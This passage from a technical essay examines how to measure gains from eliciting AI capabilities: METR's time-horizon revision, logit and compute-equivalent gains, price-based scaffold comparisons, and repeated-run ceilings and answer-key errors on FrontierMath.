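A model's published score can also rise because the testers have changed the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its time-horizon measurements, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and replaced METR's own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and other estimates changed much more.

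| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

METR's estimate rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for a version of GPT-4. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks, along with random variation between runs. The rise for GPT-5 does not mean that somebody found a way to get 55 per cent more out of it. Better methods could not explain the fall for GPT-4 either, because a better method can never lower the best score anyone has reached. The new estimates are generally within the old margins of error, which were very wide. For Opus 4.5, the margin ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes under version 1.0 and from 170 to 729 under version 1.1.

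To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, so the new tasks must account for the rise to 320. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that its old scaffold, which included different prompts, got slightly more out of them. The change of software was therefore partly an unintended change of elicitation method.

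The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. METR could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

The safest approach is to compare scores only within one version of a test, and to re-run old checkpoints whenever the test changes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes this possible because it has both versions on one page, with links to the code and raw data. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and altered another 53, so researchers can check an apparent gain on the 102 that stayed the same.

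## Putting the size of findings into a common unit

Re-testing an unchanged checkpoint gives the size of a finding in percentage points on one set of tasks. Points on one test do not convert into points on another, and they can mislead even within a single test. A five-point gain from 50 to 55 per cent cuts a model's failures by a tenth, while the same gain from 94 to 99 per cent cuts them by five-sixths. Researchers have tried other units. The logit gain rescales the percentages, the compute-equivalent gain converts an improvement into training compute, and price at fixed accuracy measures how much cheaper a technique makes the same result.

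### Logit gain

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The logit gain is the logit after a change minus the logit before it. METR (2024) measured its GPT-4 agents at 5, 30 and 38 per cent, which convert as follows.

| Agent | Success rate | Odds | Logit | Logit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
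| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% | 0.05 | −2.94 | |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, improved scaffold | 38% | 0.61 | −0.49 | 0.36 |

OpenAI's own training raised the success rate by about three times as many percentage points as METR's scaffolding did. In logits, its gain was about six times as large, because the training multiplied the odds of success by 8.1 and the scaffolding by 1.4. Converting the scaffolding's gain from 8 percentage points to 0.36 logits does not make it more statistically significant.

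Logits are a natural unit if the probability of success, p, depends only on the difference between a model's ability a and a task's difficulty d, with p = 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). The logit of p is then a − d, so a given increase in ability adds the same amount to the logit on every task. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent (0.75 logits) is nearly as large as a rise from 40 to 60 per cent (0.81 logits).

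Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, which weakens the argument. Suppose a model solves half the tasks on a test 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent of the time, for an average of 50 per cent. If its ability rises by one logit, the two rates become 98 and 13 per cent. The average rises only to 55 per cent, which looks like a gain of 0.21 logits. If every task had started at 50 per cent, the same increase in ability would have raised the score to 73 per cent, a gain of one full logit.

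Logits also exaggerate small errors near the ends of the scale. METR's margin of error for the base model was 2 points either way. If the true rate was 3 per cent, the gain from OpenAI's training was 2.63 logits, and if it was 7 per cent, the gain was 1.74. With ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.4 per cent at one reasoning setting and 99.9 at another. The 1.5-point difference is 2.8 logits, more than OpenAI's training added to GPT-4 in METR's test. A score of 0 or 100 per cent has no logit.

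METR used another unit, the model generation, when it compared the gain from OpenAI's training with the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR warned that this comparison might understate the gain from training, because its staff had developed their techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better, which would make the gap between the generations smaller and the gain from training larger relative to it.

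### Compute-equivalent gain

A generation of models is a vague unit, but researchers can at least estimate training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) proposed using it to compare techniques. Researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute C, first without the technique and then with it, and call the second score p*. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If a new prompt lifts a model to the score of one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. The definition assumes that developers use compute efficiently at every scale, since otherwise C′ is larger than it needs to be.

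Estimating C′ requires a scaling relation, a rule for how scores rise with training compute. Davidson and colleagues usually avoided fitting one by finding a smaller model that used the technique and beat a larger model that did not. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

One of their cases is verification, a method that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021 for school mathematics problems. Cobbe and colleagues had a GPT-3 model attempt 7,500 training problems 100 times each, then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict which attempts were correct. On a new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions, the copy rates them, and the highest-rated one becomes the answer. A model with 6 billion parameters and this verifier beat a model with 175 billion parameters that Cobbe and colleagues had only fine-tuned to give correct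 answers. OpenAI had trained both on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 26. (175 divided by 6 is 29. The figure of 26 fits 6.7 billion parameters, the size they use elsewhere for the smaller model.)

The verifier's training data came to about 150 million tokens (200 tokens per solution × 100 solutions per problem × 7,500 problems), which is 0.05 per cent of 300 billion tokens. Each answer takes about 200 times as much compute as before, because the system has to write 100 solutions and rate 100.

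When no such pair of models exists, Davidson and colleagues use a formula. Suppose a larger model took R times the compute of a smaller one and scores D points higher, and a technique raises the smaller model's score by Δ points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the compute-equivalent gain is

R^(Δ/D).

They applied this to an improved verifier that Lightman and colleagues had trained on human judgements of each reasoning step. Earlier verifiers learned only from final answers. The new verifier raised the score by about 8 percentage points. A model with roughly 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, at 72 per cent against 52. The improvement was therefore equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

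The result depends heavily on D. If the larger model had scored 62 per cent, the same 8 points would have been worth 200^(8/10), or about 69. A technique therefore looks most valuable on tests where extra compute helps least. If extra compute does not help at all, the gain has no finite value.

The formula can also give a rough figure for METR's scaffolding. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, and METR gained about 26 points by switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The 8 points from scaffolding are then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(8/26), or about 2. This is very approximate, since the two models differ in more than compute and OpenAI has not published the compute for either.

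### The range of gains and their costs

Davidson and colleagues sorted techniques into five classes. Tool enhancements teach a model to use software such as a search engine, and prompting enhancements change the input. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's work, often across several copies of it. Solution-choice enhancements generate many answers and choose among them, and data enhancements produce better fine-tuning data. The table gives an example of each.

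| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training compute) | Cost per answer (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | More than 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | More than 10 on programming | None | 80 |
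| Solution choice | Verification | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on general science; more than 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | 1 |

Most of the measurable techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI's short summary of the paper, also titled *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 and a one-time cost below 10 per cent of the original training cost, often below 0.1 per cent. Producing an answer costs no more in most cases and up to about 100 times more in some, although the full paper gives 200 times for verification.

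Because the one-time cost is low, a great many people can afford to find improvements to a model that very few organisations could have trained. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4, so fine-tuning at 0.01 per cent of that would cost about $5,000.

The table includes a result from fine-tuning on cleaned data with a tenth of the original training compute. This is closer to teaching the model a new capability than to eliciting one it already had, so the result is not a finding about the released checkpoint.

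Davidson and colleagues worked only from results that others had published by 2023, usually one paper for each technique, and they have little confidence in any individual estimate. Researchers tend to publish results on the tests where their method does best, which pushes the estimates up. Inefficient training of the larger models also pushes them up. The figure of 9 for chain of thought comes from PaLM, Google's family of language models, where a 62-billion-parameter version with step-by-step prompts beat a 540-billion-parameter version with ordinary prompts. Google had trained the larger version on too little data for its size, which made it easier to beat.

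An appendix repeats the estimate for chain of thought with a newer family of models, which Davidson and colleagues expect to have been trained more efficiently. The gain was only between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight datasets, probably in part because these datasets involve less mathematics. The eighth, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, gave a gain of 0.05, which would normally mean that the technique hurt performance. But the model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 52 billion, so the fitted line sloped downwards and the method converted a higher score into less compute. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate meaningless.

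The straight-line assumption can also fail in the other direction. The fitted line gave a gain of 1.2 million on a benchmark of competition mathematics for cleaned data combined with a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high and attribute them to the scaling model. They give no number when a technique makes a new kind of task possible. A bare language model cannot browse the web however much compute its developer uses, so there is no C′ to estimate.

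### Forecasting the total

Forecasting what a released checkpoint will be able to do requires an estimate of the combined gain from all later techniques. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos attempted such a forecast for the risk-assessment work of SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk. They focused mainly on models whose weights are public or stolen. They defined the total gain at a given date as the compute-equivalent gain of the best feasible combination of techniques available by then, and estimated that it grows about tenfold a year.

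Lifland and colleagues started from the estimates by Davidson and colleagues, added some techniques, and reduced most of the figures to fit an imaginary "average task". For example, WebGPT, which browses the web, had a gain of about 20 on question answering. Lifland and colleagues judged that it helped with two of their five broad kinds of task, so they entered its gain as 20 × 2/5, or 8.

They then multiplied the gains from different techniques together, after raising each added gain to a power between 0 and 1, which they called its composability. Without this adjustment, they would have been assuming that each technique works as well on an improved model as on a plain one. Toolformer had a gain of 7 but overlapped with WebGPT, so they gave it a composability of 0.3. This multiplied the running total for tools by 7^0.3, or about 1.8, raising it from 9 to 16. To combine the five classes,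 they ranked the class totals from largest to smallest and raised them to the powers 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, each power being 0.6 times the one before.

By October 2023 their totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these together would give about 860 million, but their formula gives about 45,000, and that result changes enormously with the constant of 0.6. The table's totals come from putting the October 2023 figures into the formula, and its growth rates are those Lifland and colleagues report.

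| Composability constant | Total gain by October 2023 | Growth in powers of ten per year | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 | 40 |

Lifland and colleagues consider all four constants defensible. At these growth rates, effective compute would grow between twofold and sixfold during a developer's planned six-month safety buffer.

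Lifland and colleagues warn that their write-up contains "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work" and ask readers not to take the growth rate too seriously. Some entries justify this caution. For example, the running total for data rises from 30 to 134 when they add a technique with a composability of zero, which should leave the total unchanged, possibly because a technique is missing from the table.

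They also name biases that they expect to roughly cancel out. People spend more and more computing power on running these techniques, which accounts for part of the apparent progress. But they probably missed many techniques or could not measure them, which would make the estimate too low. Over longer periods they expect diminishing returns, with a ceiling on some tasks. In their example, no later technique could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which limits GPT-2's gain on that task to less than 10,000. The formula's total of 45,000 is above that ceiling.

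Lifland and colleagues concluded that the compute-equivalent gain has serious flaws, particularly over long periods. They tentatively recommend measuring how raw scores change instead and running experiments that apply combinations of techniques to one fixed model.

### Price at equal accuracy

Using price as the common unit avoids having to estimate training compute. Researchers can run the same model in two scaffolds and compare what each costs to reach a given accuracy. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents. The data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on eight benchmarks for tasks including software repair, web browsing and scientific programming. Most models ran both in a general-purpose scaffold and in one built for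 the particular benchmark.

In some cases the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with improvements in algorithms, which typically cut the price of a given performance about tenfold a year. On that basis, the best scaffold changes were worth roughly two years of progress. Most specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, but some did so only by using many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that scaffolds built for one benchmark may not work as well elsewhere.

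The hundredfold figure also depends on the baseline. Almost every comparison is with one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code. A worse baseline would have made the specialist scaffolds look even better. The data do not cover enough time to show whether scaffolds are improving. Price, like compute, also cannot measure the size of findings that reveal an entirely new ability. If a model can do a task in only one of two scaffolds, there is no equal accuracy at which to compare prices.

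Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether the model or the scaffold mattered more. They measured accuracy in logits because a point gained near the top of the scale often represents a larger improvement than a point near the middle. Price and benchmark alone explained about 52 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Adding the scaffold's identity to these improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity did.

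This result covers only how much models and scaffolds differ at the same price. Better models usually cost more, so adjusting for price removes part of the difference between models, and the result doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass, and they had Claude Opus carry out and review the data analysis under their guidance.

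The two factors rank differently in other comparisons. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a comparison by Bandel and colleagues in which the choice of proprietary model explained more of the overall variation than the design of the agent, although the design still mattered for any given model. In *MASEval* (2026), the choice of software framework made about as much difference as the choice among models of similar capability. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 on a set of travel-planning tasks in one framework and 59.5 in another, but this was the most striking result in the comparison, so it is a poor guide to the typical gap.

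*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* shows why the unit matters. For most pairs of scaffolds, the difference in score was too small to distinguish from chance. But cost and waiting time depended on the combination of model and scaffold, and each scaffold had its own typical way of failing, which appeared with both models tested. Most changes of scaffold would therefore not count as findings if measured in points or logits, but a comparison of prices could still show a difference.

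### Gains that differ by model and task

Any single multiplier for a technique assumes that the technique does roughly the same for every model. Gains that differ in points can still be equal in logits, since 20 points in the middle of the scale can be the same number of logits as 5 points near the top. Starace tested this on the GAIA questions with a logistic regression, which works in logits. The effect of a scaffold still varied significantly from model to model, whichever way he treated the runs spoiled by the software defect. Comparing prices didn't give a simple ranking of scaffolds either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the scaffold that plans before acting was the cheapest combination at both levels of difficulty and the most accurate at the harder level.

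Some changes of scaffold make a model worse. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that moving from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialist research scaffold improved some models and harmed others. Any two models had only a 58 per cent chance of keeping their relative order, when a random reordering would give 50 per cent. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made models cheaper and more accurate. Across all the benchmarks, changes that helped models uniformly were about as common as changes with mixed effects.

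Averaging an effect across models can hide differences between them. Suppose a new scaffold raises model A from 40 to 60 per cent and lowers model B from 60 to 50 per cent. In logits, A gains 0.81 and B loses 0.41, so the average is a gain of 0.20, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.2. Using that multiplier for both models would understate A's gain and report B's loss as a gain.

A worse score cannot lower the best one a model has already reached, so the finding raises the estimate of what A can do by 0.81 logits and leaves the estimate for B unchanged. A forecaster who applied the average to both models would underestimate A's improvement and credit B with an ability that nobody has seen.

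A method's compute-equivalent gain also varies by task. InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training GPT-3 on human instructions and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some language benchmarks, and none on many others. Davidson and colleagues regard the largest figure as too optimistic because it was measured by human preference, which OpenAI had trained the model to satisfy. Later readers cannot work back to the scores from a multiplier alone. To calculate the logit gain or compare prices, they need the number of successes and attempts before and after the improvement, the cost per attempt, the checkpoint and the tasks.

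## Repeated attempts on a fixed set of problems

The number of attempts also affects how much of a model's ability a score shows. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so it may fail a problem four times and solve it on the fifth with the same weights, prompt and tools. Researchers can run one checkpoint many times on a fixed set of problems and plot the number solved at least once against the number of runs, which gives a discovery curve. The share solved at least once in N runs is usually called pass@N.

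### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose that the model solves problem i with probability p_i on any run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it fails all of n runs is (1 − p_i)^n, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. Adding these chances gives

expected number solved after n runs = the sum over all problems i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

On a hypothetical list of 100 problems, the model solves 40 half the time (p = 0.5), 20 one time in twenty (p = 0.05), and the other 40 never (p = 0).

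| Runs | Solved from the 40 with p = 0.5 | Solved from the 20 with p = 0.05 | Total | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 21.0 | |
| 2 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 3.7 | 41.2 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 39.8 | 6.7 | 46.6 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 11.2 | 51.2 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 40.0 | 16.1 | 56.1 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 59.2 | 3.1 |

The model solves 21 problems in a single run, about a third of the 60 it can solve. After ten runs, it has solved about 48 different problems.

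The gain from each doubling falls until 16 runs and then rises slightly, because runs only then start solving the 20 harder problems. Someone who stopped at eight runs and assumed the gains would keep shrinking at the same rate would expect the curve to level off at about 49.

Even harder problems would probably not show up at all. If ten of the "impossible" problems actually had p = 0.001, the true ceiling would be 70, but 32 runs would find only 0.3 of them on average, and 1,000 runs only about six. A flat curve after n runs shows that few problems have a success probability near 1/n, but it gives little information about problems with a much smaller probability.

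The method also needs questions that a model cannot answer by luck. With four answer options, random guessing has a 99.99 per cent chance of getting any given question right at least once in 32 runs. A high pass@N is useful in practice only if someone can tell which of the N answers is correct.

### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

FrontierMath suits repeated runs because its answers are typically large integers or complicated exact expressions. Its problems have known answers, unlike those in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

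Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) examined how much of the benchmark models could solve through repeated attempts alone. Earlier work on other benchmarks had suggested that pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, rises in proportion to the logarithm of N, so each doubling of N adds the same number of problems. This happens when success probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many problems between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If the pattern continued without limit, a model would eventually solve every problem.

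Epoch did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, its product with web search, 16 times, and Epoch graded those runs.

| Runs | GPT-5: problems solved | Gain (points) | ChatGPT Agent: problems solved | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | | 80 | |
| 2 | 101 | 5.4 | 99 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 114 | 4.5 | 117 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 123 | 3.3 | 130 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 130 | 2.1 | 142 | 4.0 |
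| 32 | 134 | 1.5 | | |

GPT-5's gains shrank by about one percentage point with each doubling of the number of runs. Continuing that trend gives another half a point at 64 runs and then nothing, so Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would level off somewhere below 50 per cent. For ChatGPT Agent, the same reasoning gives gains of 3, 2 and 1 points over the next three doublings, about 6 in all. Epoch acknowledged that the true curve might instead keep rising very slowly without limit.

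Epoch randomly drew ten of the 125 problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. It solved none of them. This rules out GPT-5 solving a large number of the 125 with 100 more runs on each, but not a moderate number. Even if GPT-5 had been certain to solve 31 of them, about a tenth of the benchmark, within 100 runs, a random draw of ten would have missed all 31 about 5 per cent of the time.

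The check is weaker still for problems that a model very rarely solves. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. The model would need about 709 runs for an even chance of solving it, and Epoch would still call the problem "within reach". If all ten problems had been like that, there would have been about a 38 per cent chance that the 1,000 extra runs solved none of them.

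### From one model to a cap for all of them

Epoch then pooled all 127 of its runs. Besides the runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, these included 52 of various models from its benchmarking work, 20 of OpenAI's o4-mini, 6 from miscellaneous experiments and one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 per cent.

The six groups of runs mostly solved the same problems. Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two groups. The 32 runs of GPT-5 contributed only one problem that no other group had solved, while ChatGPT Agent contributed 14. Epoch attributes those 14 to web search, since some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure results that a model can look up and adapt. In the notation above, p_i depends on both the checkpoint and the elicitation method, so a new tool can raise it from almost nothing, which 31 more runs of GPT-5 with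 the same method could not do.

To estimate a cap, Epoch started with the 57 per cent and added 1 point for further runs of GPT-5 and 6 points for further runs of ChatGPT Agent, reaching 64 per cent. It had no good curve for the other models, so it assumed that further runs of them would add another 6 points, for a total of 70 per cent.

Adding these gains assumes that no two models would solve the same new problems, which makes the cap too high. Assuming that gains shrink steadily to zero could make it too low, as in the worked example. The 6 points for the other models are a guess. Overall, the cap is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

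The figure also covers only that month's models and methods. Epoch had planned to run GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but a software bug caused the runs to use the medium one. Epoch thought the high setting might raise GPT-5's ceiling by a few points. A scaffold with other tools, or a method not yet invented, could change the figure by more.

### Errors in the problems

Epoch also allowed for errors in the benchmark. It assumed that 10 per cent of the problems had errors, up from its original estimate of 7, and concluded that about 20 per cent of the problems were out of reach for current models. The assumed error rate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors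 in 42 per cent of problems across all four tiers. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5.

Such errors affect a saturation study more than an ordinary score. If a problem's answer key is wrong, the grader rejects the right answer every time, so p is zero however good the model is, and the curve flattens because of the key. Wrong keys probably accumulated among the problems that no model had solved, and Epoch drew the ten problems for its extra runs from that group. Some of those 1,000 attempts may have been correct.

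The closest thing to a later test of GPT-5 supports this reading. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page of benchmark results, lists a score of 55 per cent on what is almost certainly the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. Single runs on the old problems had scored between 25 and 29 per cent depending on the settings, and Epoch expected even unlimited runs to stay below 50 per cent. Other models' scores rose too, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes the rankings as broadly unchanged. Settings may account for some of GPT-5's rise, but raising its reasoning effort from medium to high had added only two points on the old set. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from correcting the problems, and the 50 per cent cap does not hold for the corrected set.

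Estimating a new cap would take another series of runs of the same models on the corrected problems, because a single score is not enough. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a selective list of its work with entries up to September 2026, includes the 2025 study but no repeat of it.

### Why later models do not test the cap

Newer models have scored much higher. The best score on the corrected Tier 4 is 100 per cent, compared with 22 for GPT-5. But the cap was an estimate of what the models of October 2025 could do with more runs. A newer model has its own probabilities of success, so its score is no evidence of how those earlier models would do.

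In 2025, Epoch also asked whether a higher score comes from solving familiar problems more reliably or from solving problems no model had solved before. Results from later models can answer this question. Epoch kept a count of how many of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original set any model had ever solved.

| Model tested | Result for that model | Solved by any model so far |
|---|---|---|
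| GPT-5 Pro | 6 problems in each of two runs, 8 in total | 9 (19%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 problems in one run | 17 (35%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% over ten runs | 20 (42%) |

A single run can miss problems that a model is able to solve. Each GPT-5 Pro run solved only six of the eight problems that its runs solved in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, of which earlier models had already solved 11. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 added one new problem, and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro added another, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Much of the improvement therefore came from newer models reliably solving problems that older ones had solved once.

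The counts also depend on the answer keys. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two problems and realised that it had marked some correct earlier solutions as wrong, including one by GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5 Pro's solution dates from its own run, but Epoch recognised it as correct only after a newer model came out.

### FrontierMath Erdős

A benchmark of open problems has no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the set of 68 hard problems that Bloom selected, requires a Lean proof of each conjecture or its negation that a computer can check. Repeated attempts are therefore useful in practice, because a user can recognise a success without already knowing the answer.

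In FrontierMath Erdős, a model gets one attempt at each problem, which ends when the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. The model has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

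One failed attempt each is weak evidence that the older models could not have solved these two problems. Requiring a formal proof also leaves some ability unmeasured, since a model may find the right argument but run out of budget while writing it in Lean. The natural-language proof that settled the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

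Epoch also reran Astra on the problems with larger budgets and changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. The next table sorts these solutions by cost, using figures from *FrontierMath Erdős*.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Successes costing up to $100 | Up to $200 | Up to $300 | At any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
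| 126 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of success on a problem depends on the budget for each attempt as well as on the model. Astra solved problem 74 every time, but at costs from $47 to $271, so with a limit of $100 it would have appeared to solve the problem only one time in three. Counting the attempts that cost less than a limit gives only a rough estimate of the success rate under that limit, because the agent can see how much money it has left and may pace its work accordingly.

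Epoch completed two to five attempts on each of 56 other problems, 172 attempts in total, and Astra solved none of them. So few failures are only weak evidence that Astra cannot solve a given problem.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch compares this with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, the cost of 68 attempts at $300 each. The run actually cost nearly twice that. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had therefore spent between $545 and $572, and 68 attempts at those amounts come to about $37,000. Epoch later corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's real prices. This excluded Astra's $405 disproof of problem 1 in the same run.

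Astra therefore solved three problems with the first $37,000 or so, at about $12,000 each. The other $183,000 added only two more, at about $90,000 each, although some of it went on repeating problems Astra had already solved. New findings cost more as the easier ones run out, which matches the flattening Epoch saw in the GPT-5 curve.

### Effort and calendar time

The formula for repeated runs depends on calendar time only through the number of runs. If people have made N(t) runs in total by time t, the expected number of problems solved by then is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N(t) over all problems i.

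Suppose one group runs a model on the 100 problems in the worked example 32 times in the week after the model's release. It finds about 56 solutions, all with a time to discovery of a week or less. A second group runs the same model on the same problems once a month. It finds about 21 solutions in the first month and the other 35 over the next 31 months. Both groups find the same number of solutions, but the second group's dates make the model's abilities seem slow to find. The two groups' curves coincide when solutions are plotted against the number of runs instead of time.

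The benchmark's list of solved problems shows how calendar dates can mislead. Epoch had announced five solutions by 1 September, and the count in *FrontierMath Erdős* had reached 17 by 29 October. OpenAI's October collection of proofs had solved many of the problems at once, and the effort behind it was on a different scale from Epoch's, so the increase need not mean that progress suddenly accelerated.

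No single unit of effort works for every comparison. Counting attempts gives a $47 attempt the same weight as a $1,384 attempt. Tokens measure the work better, but tokens from different models are not equivalent. Dollars allow comparisons between models, but prices change, and Epoch's stand-in prices were wrong by a factor of about two. None of these units includes the time people spend on prompts and scaffolds. Recording attempts, tokens and cost lets later readers choose the unit that suits their question.

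Calendar dates still matter because people can do more runs on any day but cannot use a method before someone invents it. A usable entry for GPT-5 would give its release date, 7 August 2025, and the study's publication date, 17 October, 71 days later. It would also record that 32 runs at medium reasoning effort, with a budget of a million tokens per problem and no web search, solved 134 of 290 problems under the original answer keys. If someone repeats the runs on the corrected problems, readers could tell how much of any change in the ceiling came from the keys and how much from new methods.

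## Statistical estimates of what has not been found yet

Epoch AI always knew how many problems remained unsolved when it ran GPT-5 repeatedly on a set of 290. People who look for new capabilities in a released model have no complete list to check against, so they know only what they have found and how often each finding has come up. Ecologists counting species and linguists counting words have the same difficulty, and statisticians have developed methods that use the frequencies of what has been seen to estimate what is still missing.

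### Butterflies and Shakespeare's vocabulary

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he could expect if he went back for two more years. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. Fisher alternately added and subtracted these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on) and estimated that Corbet would find 75 new species.

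The rare catches provide most of the information about how many species Corbet missed. He nearly missed each species he caught only once, so a long list of single catches suggests that he missed many others. If he had caught every species dozens of times, he would have found few new ones on a second trip.

In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted asked the same question about Shakespeare's vocabulary. His works contain 884,647 words, 31,534 of them distinct. From the number of words he used only once, twice and so on, they estimated that he knew more than twice as many distinct words as he used.

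### The chance that the next report is new

The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

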